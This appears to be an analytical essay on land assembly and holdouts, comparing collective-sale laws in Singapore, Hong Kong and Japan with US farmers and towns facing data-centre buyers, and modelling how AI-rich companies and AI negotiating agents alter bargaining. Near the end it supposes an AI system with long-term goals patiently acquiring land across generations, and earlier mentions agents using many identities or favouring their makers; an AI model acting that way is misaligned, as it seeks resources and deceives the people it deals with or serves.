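On 8 September 2026 Singapore's parliament lowered the threshold for collective sales to 70 per cent for developments aged 40 to 59 years and to 65 per cent for older ones. Law Minister Edwin Tong argued that ageing buildings become too expensive to maintain. About 20,000 homes in nearly 250 developments are at least 40 years old (Ng, 2026, *Lower collective sale thresholds address upkeep cost of old properties, facilitate renewal*). The 78 per cent support at Pine Grove would have been enough under the 70 per cent rule.

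Setting the threshold for a collective sale partly determines which owners will be disappointed. In *Balancing stakes in en bloc deals*, Gee writes that a threshold of 100 per cent lets one person keep hundreds of households in a deteriorating building, while a simple majority gives dissent no weight. In *Speech by Andre Low On Land Titles (Strata) (Amendment) Bill* (2026), Low, an opposition member, supported the lower thresholds but warned that a smaller majority could now force unwilling owners to sell their homes.

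Owners who want to stay have to win every vote, because one successful sale ends the development. Pine Grove was on its fifth attempt in August 2026. The new law makes repeated attempts harder. The Ministry of Law's *Proposed Amendments to the Collective Sale Regime* (2026) explains that 35 per cent of owners must now support starting the process, up from 20 or 25 per cent, depending on how support is counted. The committee has six months instead of twelve to collect signatures. A failed attempt triggers three years of restrictions instead of two, during which owners can try again only if at least half of them ask to. It is too early for sales figures under the new rules.

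### Hong Kong's compulsory sales

In Hong Kong, a developer buys flats one at a time, and once it owns enough of the building it can ask the Lands Tribunal to order a sale of the whole. The law doesn't give owners a vote on a joint price. An owner who expects the developer to reach the threshold gains little by refusing. The law therefore lets a developer overcome a last holdout, but buying flats one at a time still puts pressure on the other owners.

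The tribunal must find that the building's age or condition justifies redevelopment and that the developer has made reasonable efforts to buy the remaining flats. The whole property then goes to auction, with a reserve price based on the site's redevelopment value. Minority owners share in that value, whereas American owners usually don't when a city takes their homes.

The threshold was originally 90 per cent, and in 2010 the government cut it to 80 per cent for some properties, including buildings at least 50 years old. The tribunal issued 21 sale orders from 1999 to January 2010, according to the Legislative Council's *Summary of Key Issues Covered in Past Lands Tribunal Judgments* (2010). It issued 113 from January 2011 to July 2021, a period of about the same length, according to the Development Bureau's *LCQ9*. The lower threshold probably explains part of this fivefold increase, but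 the number of Hong Kong buildings aged 50 or more also rose, from 4,500 to 9,600 in the decade to 2022 (Legislative Council, 2024).

In the later period, 133 of the 246 completed cases ended without an order. A developer doesn't need an order if the remaining owners agree to sell while the case is pending, so these cases weren't necessarily victories for the holdouts.

The government lowered the thresholds again in December 2024. In designated districts, a developer needs 70 per cent of a building aged 50 to 59 and 65 per cent of an older one (*Land redevelopment bill published*, 2023). The first order under the new law came only in June 2026, for a Henderson Land project in Hung Hom with a reserve price of HK$580 million, according to the estate agency Midland IC&I (2026).

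Owners can also organise before a developer has bought most of the building. A public service in Hong Kong helps them to sell jointly. The Urban Renewal Authority announced in *URA Enhances its Joint Sale Facilitating Service to Promote Redevelopment* (2024) that owners of 40 per cent of a building could apply, down from 50 per cent. This is closer to a joint decision because the owners look for a buyer together.

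### Japanese land readjustment

Land readjustment lets Japanese owners rebuild a neighbourhood without selling it. Owners form an association, which can redraw the plots if two-thirds of the owners and leaseholders agree and together hold two-thirds of the land. Each owner gives up part of a plot. The association uses some of this land for roads and parks and sells the rest to pay for the work. An owner with 300 square metres on a muddy lane might get back 210 square metres on a proper street, and the smaller plot may be worth more.

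Japan has used this method on roughly 30 per cent of its urban land. A dissenter has to accept the new plot but can stay among the same neighbours, so the method avoids much of the loss that a buyout causes. It suits streets of houses better than a project that needs the entire site for one building. Local governments can also run these projects without the two-thirds consent that an association needs.

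### Promises made before a buyer arrives

If no law gives owners a vote, they can restrict their own future choices. Courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce an unlimited promise never to sell land, so owners need a narrower promise.

The pact on the lane, for example, lets Ames sell but makes her compensate Boyd and Cole. Courts enforce agreed damages only if they are reasonable relative to the expected loss. The agreed damages of 66 on the lane might meet that test, since Ames's sale costs her neighbours 60 even if nobody else sells. Owners who agree on sales or prices also face a risk under antitrust law.

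A covenant restricts how owners use their land and binds whoever buys it later. If the deeds to all ten lots on a street allow only one house per lot, a developer who has bought nine still can't build an apartment block, because the tenth owner can sue. The developer therefore needs every lot, even one at the corner that the building doesn't need for space. If the developer buys all ten, nobody is left to enforce the covenant.

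With a conservation easement, a landowner gives or sells a land trust or public body the right to prevent development. A farm under an easement can still be sold, but a buyer who wants to build on it has little reason to pay more than its value as a farm. The owner and any heirs give up the chance to sell it for development, so an easement suits an owner who sincerely refuses to sell to a developer, but makes no sense for one who is holding out for a higher price.

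A community land trust is a non-profit organisation that owns the land under people's homes. Residents own their houses and lease the ground, often for 99 years, and the lease usually limits the resale price. A developer needs the trust's agreement even if every household agrees to move.

| Commitment | Who can break or end it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-selling pact | Any member who sells anyway | The agreed damages, which the buyer may cover |
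| Covenant | All the owners, or the majority named in the deed; a court, if the area has changed too much | Payments for owners' consent, or a lawsuit |
| Conservation easement | Usually a court, if conservation there has become impossible or impractical | A lawsuit and payment for the trust's share of the land's value |
| Community land trust | The trust's board, often with its members' approval | The price the board demands, and perhaps repayment of public grants |

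A government with the power of eminent domain can override all four if it pays compensation. But in an unusual case in 1988, Boston let a residents' group in the Dudley Street neighbourhood use this power to take vacant private lots, which the group put into a land trust for affordable homes.

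## Data centres: refusal tested against AI companies

American farmers rarely belong to anything like a Singaporean sale committee, so a company that wants farmland for a data centre can make each of them a separate offer. Since 2024 the buyers have included some of the world's richest companies. They look for hundreds or thousands of acres with a strong power supply and often offer many times what another farmer would pay.

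### Farmers who refused

Ida Huddleston, who is 82, has lived on a farm outside Maysville, in Mason County, Kentucky, since she was 16. In 2025 an unnamed company offered her about $60,000 an acre for her 71 acres and offered her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463 acres. Farmland in the county usually sells for about $6,000 an acre. Both women turned down the offers, which totalled more than $26 million (Gioino, 2026, *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*).

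Bare had signed a contract before she backed out. She said she had worried about eminent domain and felt pressure from developers who wouldn't identify themselves. A private company can't normally take a farm, but county officials were helping this one. Forward Kentucky's *Kentucky county wants residents to sell their land* reports that, from autumn 2024, officials approached at least seven residents across a 5,000-acre area and encouraged them to sell. An owner could reasonably wonder whether the county would try to force a sale.

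Andy Grosser and his father, who raise cattle nearby, refused $35,000 an acre, or nearly $8 million in all. The buyer's representatives wanted an answer within about five days, LEX 18 reported, which left little time to compare offers with the neighbours. Some neighbours signed purchase options, according to News From The States.

The company failed to get some of the fields, but the project went ahead. Bare told a local television station that the company had redrawn its plan around the owners who agreed to sell, according to EconoTimes' *Kentucky Family Keeps Farmland as Meta Data Center Plan Advances* (2026). The county rezoned 28 properties in May 2026, according to Snyder's *Mason County gives final approval on rezoning properties for data center construction* (2026).

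In October the public learned that the buyer was Meta, after nondisclosure agreements had hidden its name for almost two years (Swartsell, 2026, *Meta to build data center outside Maysville, Kentucky*). By then the planned site covered 2,900 acres. Meta had been looking at about 5,000 acres, so it could plan the site without the 534 it had wanted from Huddleston and Bare. If Meta builds, the two women will keep their farm, but it will be next to a data centre.

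Dozens of people at Meadowland Village, a trailer park inside the site, owned no land they could refuse to sell. They told MacDonald for *'I'm being ran out of Mason County'* (2026) that the park's sale was part of the project and that they could take buy-outs of $50,000. One of them, Lisa Helphinstine, said, "I have no idea where I'm gonna go." Like the Andersons in Solano County, who farmed rented land, they depended on a landlord's decision.

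Mervin Raudabaugh, 86, turned down $15.7 million from data center developers, or $60,000 an acre, for his 261 acres in Silver Spring Township, Pennsylvania (Ma, 2026, *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers*). In December 2025 he sold the development rights instead, for just under $2 million. The money came from a tax that the township's voters approved in 2013, which costs an average household about $120 a year, according to Sullivan (2026). A land trust holds the conservation easement.

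Raudabaugh gave up less than the two figures suggest, because he still owns the farms. He was also paid for refusing, while Huddleston and Bare were not. Sullivan reports that only four townships in Pennsylvania west of Chester County have a preservation fund created by referendum. Estate agents kept calling Raudabaugh after he signed the easement.

According to Tangermann's *Farmer Hailed as Hero for Rejecting Huge Payment*, the developers' offer was part of a package with three neighbouring owners. It isn't clear what became of the package without him. Other developers were already at work in the same county, where crews began blasting in spring 2026 for PAX-1, a $15 billion project with three campuses (Spotlight PA, 2026). Raudabaugh said that "the rest of every square inch is going to get built on."

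A family at Muncy Farms, elsewhere in Pennsylvania, also refused to sell, and the developer turned to land nearby, according to News From The States. The owners in each of these cases kept their land, but none of them is known to have stopped a data centre. However, reporters would be unlikely to hear about a developer who gave up after a few private conversations.

Jeff Swinehart, who runs the trust that holds Raudabaugh's easement, says developers can't put together enough land in Lancaster County because its farms average 75 acres (Allred, 2026, *Pennsylvania Farmer Rejects $15 Million Offer*). A 1,700-acre campus would take about 23 such farms. But Swinehart also credits local support for preservation, and his trust has protected 618 farms, so the size of the farms may not be the main obstacle.

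### Bermuda Drive

Bermuda Drive, near New Albany, Ohio, is a loop of 37 homes. Data centres and building sites owned by Meta, Amazon and Microsoft now surround it, along with a chip factory that Intel is building. Karen and Denton Bucher bought a house there more than twenty years ago, when they retired. They told Cleland and Dutta (2026), in *The Residents Forced to Choose Amid Ohio's Tech Boom*, that noise keeps them awake.

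The Buchers have spent months negotiating with the New Albany Company, owned by the billionaire Leslie Wexner. They have heard a rumour that Meta wants their land, and Meta already owns the parcels directly east and north through a subsidiary. They and their neighbours expect to leave within a year, after which all 37 houses will be demolished.

This partly resembles the lane where Ames, Boyd and Cole lived, because other people's sales seem to have made staying worse. But the land around the loop was mostly open fields, so the households probably lost the place they had chosen through sales they had no part in. The harm also came from what the buyers built, since the Buchers would have had little reason to leave if the fields had been sold but remained fields.

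Nobody has published figures for what the houses were worth before and after, or for what the New Albany Company is offering. Suppose a house was worth $400,000 to its owner when it had fields around it and is worth $250,000 to her now, while the lot is worth $1 million to a technology company. If the buyer has all the bargaining power, she sells for $250,000, a price she would once have refused. If they split the gain evenly, she gets $625,000 and ends up better off than before the first data centre arrived. The noise makes her more willing to sell in both cases, but whether she ends up worse off depends on the price.

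Some developers buy neighbouring homes after committing to a site. Ross's *Time to sell?* reports that Nscale, which is building a campus in a different Mason County, in West Virginia, has offered to buy 53 houses next to it, and that some owners are accepting. In Vineland, New Jersey, DataOne's chief executive told WHYY that the company had bought most of the homes within a few hundred feet and would house employees in them (*Vineland residents are protesting AI data center*).

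An offer to buy out neighbours can compensate them for the damage if it matches what their homes were worth before the project. It also removes the people most likely to complain. When the home builder Stanley Martin wanted to sell land in Prince William County, Virginia, to Amazon, an employee told a county supervisor that the company would consider buying out every nearby homeowner who objected. Buying all of the about 170 homes in and around the subdivision might have cost more than $100 million, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land*, while the land deal was worth $700 million.

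### Neighbours who sell together

Other landowners in Prince William County, on Pageland Lane, joined to sell more than 2,000 acres to two developers, QTS and Compass. Residents of nearby Sanders Lane then tried to put together a sale of their own, Data Center Dynamics reported. The first sale may have made the second more likely, either because the residents wanted the same high price or because they expected to dislike living beside the first project.

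In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, 96 owners sold about 1,700 acres to QTS for more than $500 million. They organised before the land went to market and stayed together through the negotiations and zoning. "Our strength was in our numbers," said Doyle Watts, who sold 23 acres and thought the group had got a better price. Most of the account in Go Lackawanna's *96 Salem Twp. landowners complete historic 1,700-acre sale* comes from the consultant who arranged the deal. But the sale weakens Swinehart's argument about small farms, since the average holding was only about 18 acres.

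Homeowners in the Regency, a development of 143 homes in Ashburn, Virginia, have tried the same thing, so far without success. In 2024 Mital Gandhi, a property developer who lives there, proposed that everybody sell to a data-centre company for $4.4 million an acre, about four times what the homes would otherwise fetch. The deal requires every household to agree. In an early poll 138 said they would accept if the price was right, but support fell once they saw the terms, according to Business Insider's *This Ashburn, Virginia, Neighborhood Wants to Sell Their Homes to Data Centers* (2026).

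| Land | Who had to agree | Offer per acre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms in Mason County, Kentucky | Each owner separately | $35,000–$60,000 | Some refused, but enough others agreed |
| Raudabaugh's farms, Pennsylvania | Raudabaugh, with three neighbours in the package | $60,000 | He refused |
| Salem Township, Pennsylvania | 96 owners acting as a group | About $300,000 | They sold |
| The Regency, Virginia | All 143 households | $4.4 million | Stalemate |

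Location explains much of the difference in price. The Salem site is next to an Amazon campus and near a nuclear power plant, and Ashburn has the highest concentration of data centres in the world. The table therefore can't show how much the Salem owners gained by bargaining together.

The homeowners at the Regency are not all bargaining for more money. Gandhi estimates that rezoning and new power lines could delay completion for about seven years, and some parents want their children to finish school first. Rick Myers wants to sell and guesses that about 60 per cent of his neighbours do too. Singapore's 80 per cent rule would have allowed a sale with the support shown in the early poll, but not with the support Myers estimates now.

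The Regency is the only case here in which separate owners' reluctance alone has held up a data-centre deal. The offer depends on every household accepting, so nobody has to accept out of fear that the neighbours will leave. But four data centres already stand within 2,000 feet of Gandhi's house, and the residents can't stop other landowners from selling land for more.

### Secrecy and payments

In October 2026, a joint investigation by newsrooms in Oregon, Pennsylvania, Michigan, New Jersey and Alabama found that developers relied on money, lawsuits and secrecy to get data centres into reluctant towns, according to Planetizen's *Data center developers are using lawsuits, cash offers to ‘overwhelm’ rural America* (2026).

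Some officials in Michigan told reporters that nondisclosure agreements prevented them from telling residents what companies were planning. One small city sued the newspaper *The Oregonian* to keep Google's water use secret, but failed.

Developers have the same reason for secrecy that Disney and Rouse had. But a county official who signs a nondisclosure agreement may later have to vote on the project, and her constituents can't tell her what they think of a plan they don't know about. The agreements have also made people more suspicious, according to NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026).

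NorthPoint Development has proposed paying $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it gets permission to build a large data centre for Amazon. Some residents call this a bribe (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Want an Animal Shelter?*). The offer differs from divide and conquer because every household would receive the same amount and couldn't get more by agreeing early. The money would also go to people who own no land on the site but would have to live near the data centre.

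Equal payments can leave a minority much worse off. If a developer offered $10,000 to each of a town's 1,000 households, the project might cause losses of $5,000 each for 600 households far from the site and $30,000 each for 400 near it. The 600 would gain by accepting and could outvote the 400, who would each be left $20,000 worse off. The developer would pay the town $10 million for a project that caused $15 million in losses.

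Most payments go to institutions. Hoplamazian reports that Compass Datacenters gave $15 million for an animal shelter in Ellis County, Texas. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies donated $10 million towards a recreation centre in Saline, Michigan.

### The lawsuit against Saline Township

In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a farming community of about 3,000 people, refused to rezone the project's site, which was farmland that private owners had agreed to sell. Planetizen writes that the township "declined to sell its land", but the township did not own the site. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding data centres. The board settled within weeks and let the project go ahead.

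The township board voted on the matter, though Gioino describes the vote as a decision by residents. This matters because a board can settle a lawsuit without asking residents again. The data centre, for OpenAI and Oracle, is now a $43 billion project.

Because the case was settled, no judge decided whether the refusal was legal. Michigan law forbids local zoning decisions that totally prohibit a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, with exceptions such as the lack of a suitable site. The township could have argued that it had no suitable site or that nobody needed a data centre there, but it would have had to pay lawyers to fight a developer with far more money. The farmers Flannery sued in California faced a similar choice, although they were defending a decision about their own land.

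At least four towns in New Jersey face legal threats for refusing data centres, according to Planetizen. In Pennsylvania, courts generally expect every municipality to allow each lawful use somewhere, so a township that bans data centres outright risks a legal challenge. Many townships therefore decide only where to allow them.

State law can also make an approval hard to undo. In Middlesex Township, Pennsylvania, the planning commission recommended a data-centre zone on 27 May 2025, after hearing no public comment, and the supervisors adopted it three days later. On 24 July the developer filed a plan that, according to Middlesex Township (2026), gave it vested rights, so it could rely on the existing zoning even if the township later changed it. Although a developer who loses a vote can usually apply again, residents who notice a project after the plan is filed may be too late to stop it.

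Some developers try to avoid local zoning. In Oldham County, Kentucky, opposition led a company to move its proposed data centre to another property in 2025. The company then sought approval through the process for private utilities, which would have let it build anywhere in the county, according to Louisville Public Media (2025). The leader of the opposition, Nate Oberg, called the relocation only a "slight victory".

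In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including one at Paducah, Kentucky. A company that leases land there doesn't need a farmer to sell, and local zoning usually has less force on federal property.

### Bans, moratoria and lost elections

In a Gallup survey cited by Business Insider, 71 per cent of Americans did not want a data centre built where they live, while 53 per cent would oppose a nearby nuclear power plant. NPR reported that a poll of nearly 1,600 adults by The Economist and YouGov found about two-thirds opposed new data centres in their communities.

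Kentucky counties have responded in different ways. In September 2026 Woodford County became the first in the state to ban data centres permanently, aiming to preserve farmland (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center*). The same month, Mercer County officials rejected rules that would have allowed data centres beside a coal-fired power plant, though nobody had yet proposed one there (Niemeyer, 2026, *Mercer County officials reject regulations to allow data centers*). Boyle County adopted a one-year moratorium, PBS reported.

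The number of bans and moratoria on data centres is a poor measure of how much building they prevent. A ban in a county with no pending project may have had no effect, or it may have deterred several developers from applying. A moratorium may also end in new rules that permit data centres.

Residents of Trenton, Ohio, went further and petitioned to amend the city's charter to ban data centres above 25 megawatts. WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reported that the city approved a tax break for a data centre within days. The developer, Prologis, will pay a quarter of the usual property tax on each new building for 15 years.

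Officials have sometimes lost their jobs for supporting data centres. In Prince William County, the dispute over a proposed 2,000-acre development led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer who said candidates of both parties now had to oppose further expansion. The development includes the land that the Pageland Lane owners agreed to sell in 2021. Five years later, lawsuits were still holding up the development, although both the owners and the developers wanted the sale to go ahead.

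Two groups have tried to count the projects affected across the country. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025. It counted a further $98 billion of blocked or delayed projects in the next three months. Heatmap Pro, a research service, searched press reports, public records and company announcements, and found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times its figure for 2024.

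These totals may overstate how much residents' opposition has stopped. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a project cancelled in one county may reappear in another. Developers also cancel for other reasons, such as a lack of power or customers, which they may not mention when residents already see the cancellation as a victory. And a developer may announce a project worth billions before it has the money to build it.

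Cancellations are few compared with the number of data centres being built. Early in 2026 the United States had more than 3,000 data centres and was building about 1,200 more, according to an ABC News report that Tangermann cites. The 25 cancellations in 2025 equal about 2 per cent of the number under construction, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same kinds of project.

Owners' refusals are even harder to count. A developer who can't get the land usually never announces a project, so these records will make public opposition look more powerful than private refusal. Still, the difference between the known cases fits the theory. Huddleston and Bare could withhold 534 acres, and the company planned around them. A zoning decision can cover every parcel in a county, so a developer who loses a countywide decision can't switch to a willing neighbour's land and has to look in another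 county.

### Willing sellers and willing counties

Many owners want to sell. Farmers' costs have risen while crop prices have stayed low, and Ma reports that farm bankruptcies rose sharply in 2025. Raudabaugh himself said that other families couldn't turn down such an offer. The Van Gilders, a farming family in Livingston County, Michigan, received several bids and spent months deciding. They told WHMI that they planned to keep farming and start a local charity if the sale went through (*Van Gilder Family Says Proposed Data Center Is About Stewardship*).

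When a county refuses to rezone, the owner keeps the farm but loses the chance to sell it for ten times its agricultural value. But much of that extra value exists only because the county gives permission, and neighbours bear some of the burden. In Conewago Township, Pennsylvania, one couple's house stands entirely within the farm of a man who wants a data centre there (The Keystone). If every owner had a right to sell, that couple would have no say.

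Data centres can also bring in a lot of tax revenue. NPR found that they have helped some communities lower land taxes. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the chair of the board of supervisors defends them for their revenue. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building its Hyperion site, construction has raised sales-tax revenue and schools have benefited, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The agency's job is to attract investment, so it is unlikely to dwell on the costs.

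Competition between counties reduces what each gets. The project's supporters in Mason County argued that it would keep the area competitive with nearby cities, and officials projected 2,000 construction jobs and at least 400 permanent ones. The fiscal court, the county's governing body, then approved three agreements with Meta (Tate, 2026, *Meta is behind Mason County data center project*). Meta will get a 40-year local tax break (Niemeyer, 2026, *Meta revealed as company behind controversial Mason County hyperscale data center*) and will make payments to the county and the school district in place of the property tax.

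The usual argument for accepting such terms is that if one county refuses a project, the company will build it in another. That seems likely when many places have land and electricity, and the company's move within Oldham County is a small example. If the argument is right, a refusal protects the county that makes it but does little to limit how much the company builds.

A developer could even use this to get a deal that two counties would refuse if they decided together. Suppose a data centre would cost the county that hosts it $70 million and the county next door $50 million, partly through higher electricity bills. The developer offers $40 million to whichever county hosts it. If both counties refuse, neither loses anything. But a county that expects its neighbour to accept would lose $50 million by refusing and only $30 million by hosting, so it agrees to host.

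The counties are then in the same position as the owners on the block who sold because they expected everyone else to. The comparison holds only for costs that cross county lines, as electricity bills can. Noise and lost farmland mostly stay where the data centre is. A statewide rule would stop neighbouring counties from undercutting each other, though a company could still go to another state. Early in 2026, New York became at least the sixth state where lawmakers had proposed a moratorium, according to Tangermann.

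## What changes when the buyer is rich from AI

Land is a small expense for the companies that build AI data centres. Suppose a company wants 1,000 acres of farmland, worth $10,000 an acre, for a campus that will cost $10 billion. The land would cost $10 million at the ordinary price and $100 million at ten times that price, which is still 1 per cent of the cost of the campus.

### What the buyer can afford

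Actual prices give much the same result. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana covers about 3,650 acres, including adjacent land it bought quietly, and the company has committed more than $50 billion to the project. That much land would cost $219 million, or 0.4 per cent of the total, at the $60,000 an acre that Ida Huddleston refused in Kentucky, and about 2 per cent at the roughly $300,000 an acre that QTS paid in Salem Township. An assembly premium of 40 per cent on Huddleston's price, the top of the range for Los Angeles, would add less than 0.2 per cent to the project's cost.

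Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Meta alone plans to spend at least $135 billion, or about $370 million a day. At that rate, Meta takes less than two hours to spend $26 million, the amount Huddleston and her daughter turned down.

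AI developers have also promised to spend far more money than they have. Anthropic's amended share-sale filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within a year. The company also plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026), so it may soon have to deal with landowners itself. But a company with obligations that large may have less money to spare than its spending suggests.

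A large budget doesn't by itself make a buyer willing to pay more. Suppose building around a farm would cost a company an extra $30 million. The company would pay up to $30 million more than the farm is otherwise worth to it, whether it has $1 billion or $1 trillion. AI wealth raises offers mainly when AI makes the finished site more valuable, or when the buyer couldn't have borrowed the money without that wealth. But a billionaire who wants a valley as a private estate may well pay more as he gets richer.

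Owners don't necessarily get a share of the extra value either. On the lane, the total price fell as each lot became more valuable to the buyer, who didn't need any particular lot.

This also makes the Kentucky refusals harder to interpret. Ten times the offer to Huddleston and her daughter would have been less than Meta's capital spending for a single day, but Meta is not known to have offered anything like that. The two women may have been unwilling to sell at any price, but Meta could build without their farm, so it had little reason to test that with a much higher offer.

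### Two hundred places to build

Suppose a campus needs land from 20 owners, all of whom must agree, and each is 80 per cent likely to do so. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, so the owners will almost certainly stop the project on their land. But if the company can try 200 such sites, and everyone decides independently, the chance that at least one site sells in full is:

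1 − (1 − 0.8²⁰)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The company will probably get its campus even though owners at nearly every site turn it down. In practice the owners may also be less demanding than assumed here, since strategic refusal fell sharply in Winn and McCarter's experiment when the buyer had a substitute site.

A company that wants many campuses is in a weaker position. On average, all the owners would sell at only two or three of the 200 sites, so a company that needed ten would almost certainly fall short. Separate owners' refusals could therefore limit how much land a buyer acquires, even if they were unlikely to stop it from building one campus.

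That limit largely disappears if the company doesn't need every parcel. If any 16 of the 20 were enough, the company could assemble about 63 per cent of the sites, or about 126 of the 200. Mason County looks more like this case, since Meta's plan went ahead on a smaller site.

The 90 per cent figure also assumes that owners in different places decide independently, but they read the same news. Suppose the public mood is equally likely to be friendly, with each owner 90 per cent likely to agree, or hostile, with each 70 per cent likely to agree. The average is still 80 per cent. In the friendly case at least one of the 200 sites is practically certain to sell, but in the hostile case the chance is only about 15 per cent. The company's overall chance of getting one campus falls from 90 to about 57 per cent, even though the chance at any single site rises from about 1 to 6 per cent.

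Most Americans seem not to want a data centre where they live, but someone who objects to one next door might still sell their own farm for ten times its value.

A national law could block every American site at once, whereas a county moratorium removes only the sites in that county. If there were a 30 per cent chance that Congress would ban new campuses, a company could not raise its chance of building in the United States above 70 per cent, however many American sites it found. It could still look for sites in other countries.

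### Resources that are hard to replace

An AI-rich actor may want other things besides land, and some of them are much harder to replace than a farm.

| Resource | Who can refuse | Does it resemble an essential parcel? |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland or houses | Each owner | Usually not, because the buyer can build around a refusal or go elsewhere |
| Shares in a company | Each shareholder | No, because a majority is enough for control |
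| A strip for a power line | Each owner on the route | Yes, but the utility can often use eminent domain |
| A grid connection | The utility and its regulators | Largely, though a company may be able to build its own power plant |
| Zoning or an environmental permit | A council, county or state | Yes within its area, but another government may say yes |

Utilities and officials control most of what an AI company needs. Power lines are the exception because they cross the land of many separate owners, but they are also where the law is most likely to override those owners. The homeowners and farmers an AI company wants to buy out are therefore rarely the people who can most easily stop it.

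Even a rich buyer can't always get these resources quickly. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". Microsoft had to wait for its suppliers even though nobody had refused to deal with it.

### AI agents as negotiators

AI agents that can negotiate for a buyer would make it cheaper to approach many owners, but the saving may not matter much to a very rich buyer. If human brokers spent 40 hours on each of the 4,000 owners of the 200 sites, at $100 an hour, the bill would be $16 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of a $10 billion campus.

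What the agents know and how long they can keep negotiating may matter more. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that standard bargaining models assume people want to finish because their time is scarce. An AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start earlier, hold many negotiations at once and continue them longer.

A buyer who wants to divide owners has to estimate how much each would lose if the others sold, and decide whom to approach first. An AI agent could look for clues in land records, mortgages and local news, then revise its offer to Cole minutes after Ames signed. Shahidi and colleagues warn that firms could use detailed information about people's preferences to set personalised prices. An AI buyer could also act under hundreds of identities. Shahidi and colleagues ask whether one person should be allowed to use several,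 though they cite Disney's anonymous purchases as a useful form of secrecy.

Owners would have AI agents too. Someone who sells a house once in a decade usually faces buyers and brokers who do deals every week. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent that had learned from millions of sales could give every user the bargaining power of a frequent trader. The Grossers, in Mason County, had about five days to answer. An agent might have been able to find out in that time what their neighbours were being offered.

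An agent can do this well only if it knows what the owner wants. The same paper treats a home seller as simply trading off a high price against a quick sale. That fits somebody who has decided to move, but it would badly misrepresent Gladys Rife. The owner also has to trust whoever supplies the agent. The paper notes that if a few large firms control the underlying models, agents may favour those firms' interests. For example, a farmer might have to negotiate with Google through an agent that Google built.

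Experimental results differ on how much a stronger agent helps. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that weak agents made much larger concessions when selling to strong ones. Buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2 per cent more than when both sides had strong agents. But in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), giving the buyer a more capable agent did not necessarily get the buyer a better deal, and capability led to more even splits. When the retail price doubled, buyers' share of the gain rose from 40 to 53 per cent, so sellers did not capture most of the extra value.

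*Used Car Salesbots* (2026) reports that in all five models tested, the agent with better information got the smaller share, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. If that were true of land deals, a company might do better to keep its AI agent ignorant of the project, as Disney did with its human agents. The agents also reached a deal at least 97.5 per cent of the time, which should concern an owner who would rather not sell. These experiments involved trade in goods, where one seller's deal doesn't harm another seller, so they don't test divide and conquer.

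### Krier's bargaining clubs

The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute without a regulator if bargaining took little time and money. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier thinks AI agents could make such bargaining practical for whole neighbourhoods. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity.

In Krier's example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, and the developer's agent has to find a price every homeowner would accept. To discourage holdouts, the homeowners can have their agents bargain together in a voluntary coalition. Each homeowner privately enters the least he or she would accept, and the software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it price for the group. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming such a coalition almost instantly.

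A club like this would save the lane, because Ames, Boyd and Cole would ask for a joint price that the buyer couldn't pay. It would also charge a developer for harm to neighbours who aren't selling, which ordinary purchase prices don't cover.

The owner whose answer sets the price in the club has a reason to exaggerate, although she may not know that her answer is the highest. Krier says honesty would be the best policy, because everyone receives a common price and a member who exaggerates only risks losing the deal. But suppose nine of the ten owners on the city block would take $500,000 and the tenth would take $600,000. If all ten must agree to a common price, it has to be at least $600,000. The tenth owner could enter $690,000 instead, and the developer would still buy, because the block would cost $6.9 million and is worth $7 million to him.

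Krier would discourage exaggeration with a self-assessed tax, like the one that DeSantis and colleagues tested. He would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate the wider public for the benefits it would have received, such as lower rents or faster growth. Sincere owners would owe this money as well as bluffing ones. The amount would grow with the project's expected benefits to the public, so refusing would be hardest when an AI company's project looked most valuable. If officials believed that an AI campus would bring a region $2 billion, the families who blocked it could face a $2 billion bill.

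Krier concedes other problems. Somebody has to decide who starts with which right, and under present law a neighbour usually has no veto to sell. Wealth also affects the outcome, because a poor farmer who needs cash may sell cheaply to a rich factory. A government can break its promises, since no higher court can force it to keep them. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford good ones, and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions.

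Even if talks become easier, owners will still be tempted to let their neighbours pay, and a pact would still need an enforceable penalty. If the owners' agents exchanged prices, they would also leave a much fuller record than the farmers' messages in the Flannery case. Antitrust law could therefore become a greater obstacle to owners just as technology made it easier for them to organise.

### Patience

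A rich buyer can wait for owners to change their minds or die. Suppose a farm has a 3 per cent chance each year of coming up for sale because of a death, a debt or a divorce. The chance that it comes up for sale is 46 per cent within 20 years and 78 per cent within 50. An AI system with long-term goals could wait through several generations of owners. The Amsterdam maps suggest that personal attachment would not protect land for that long, though a conservation easement might.

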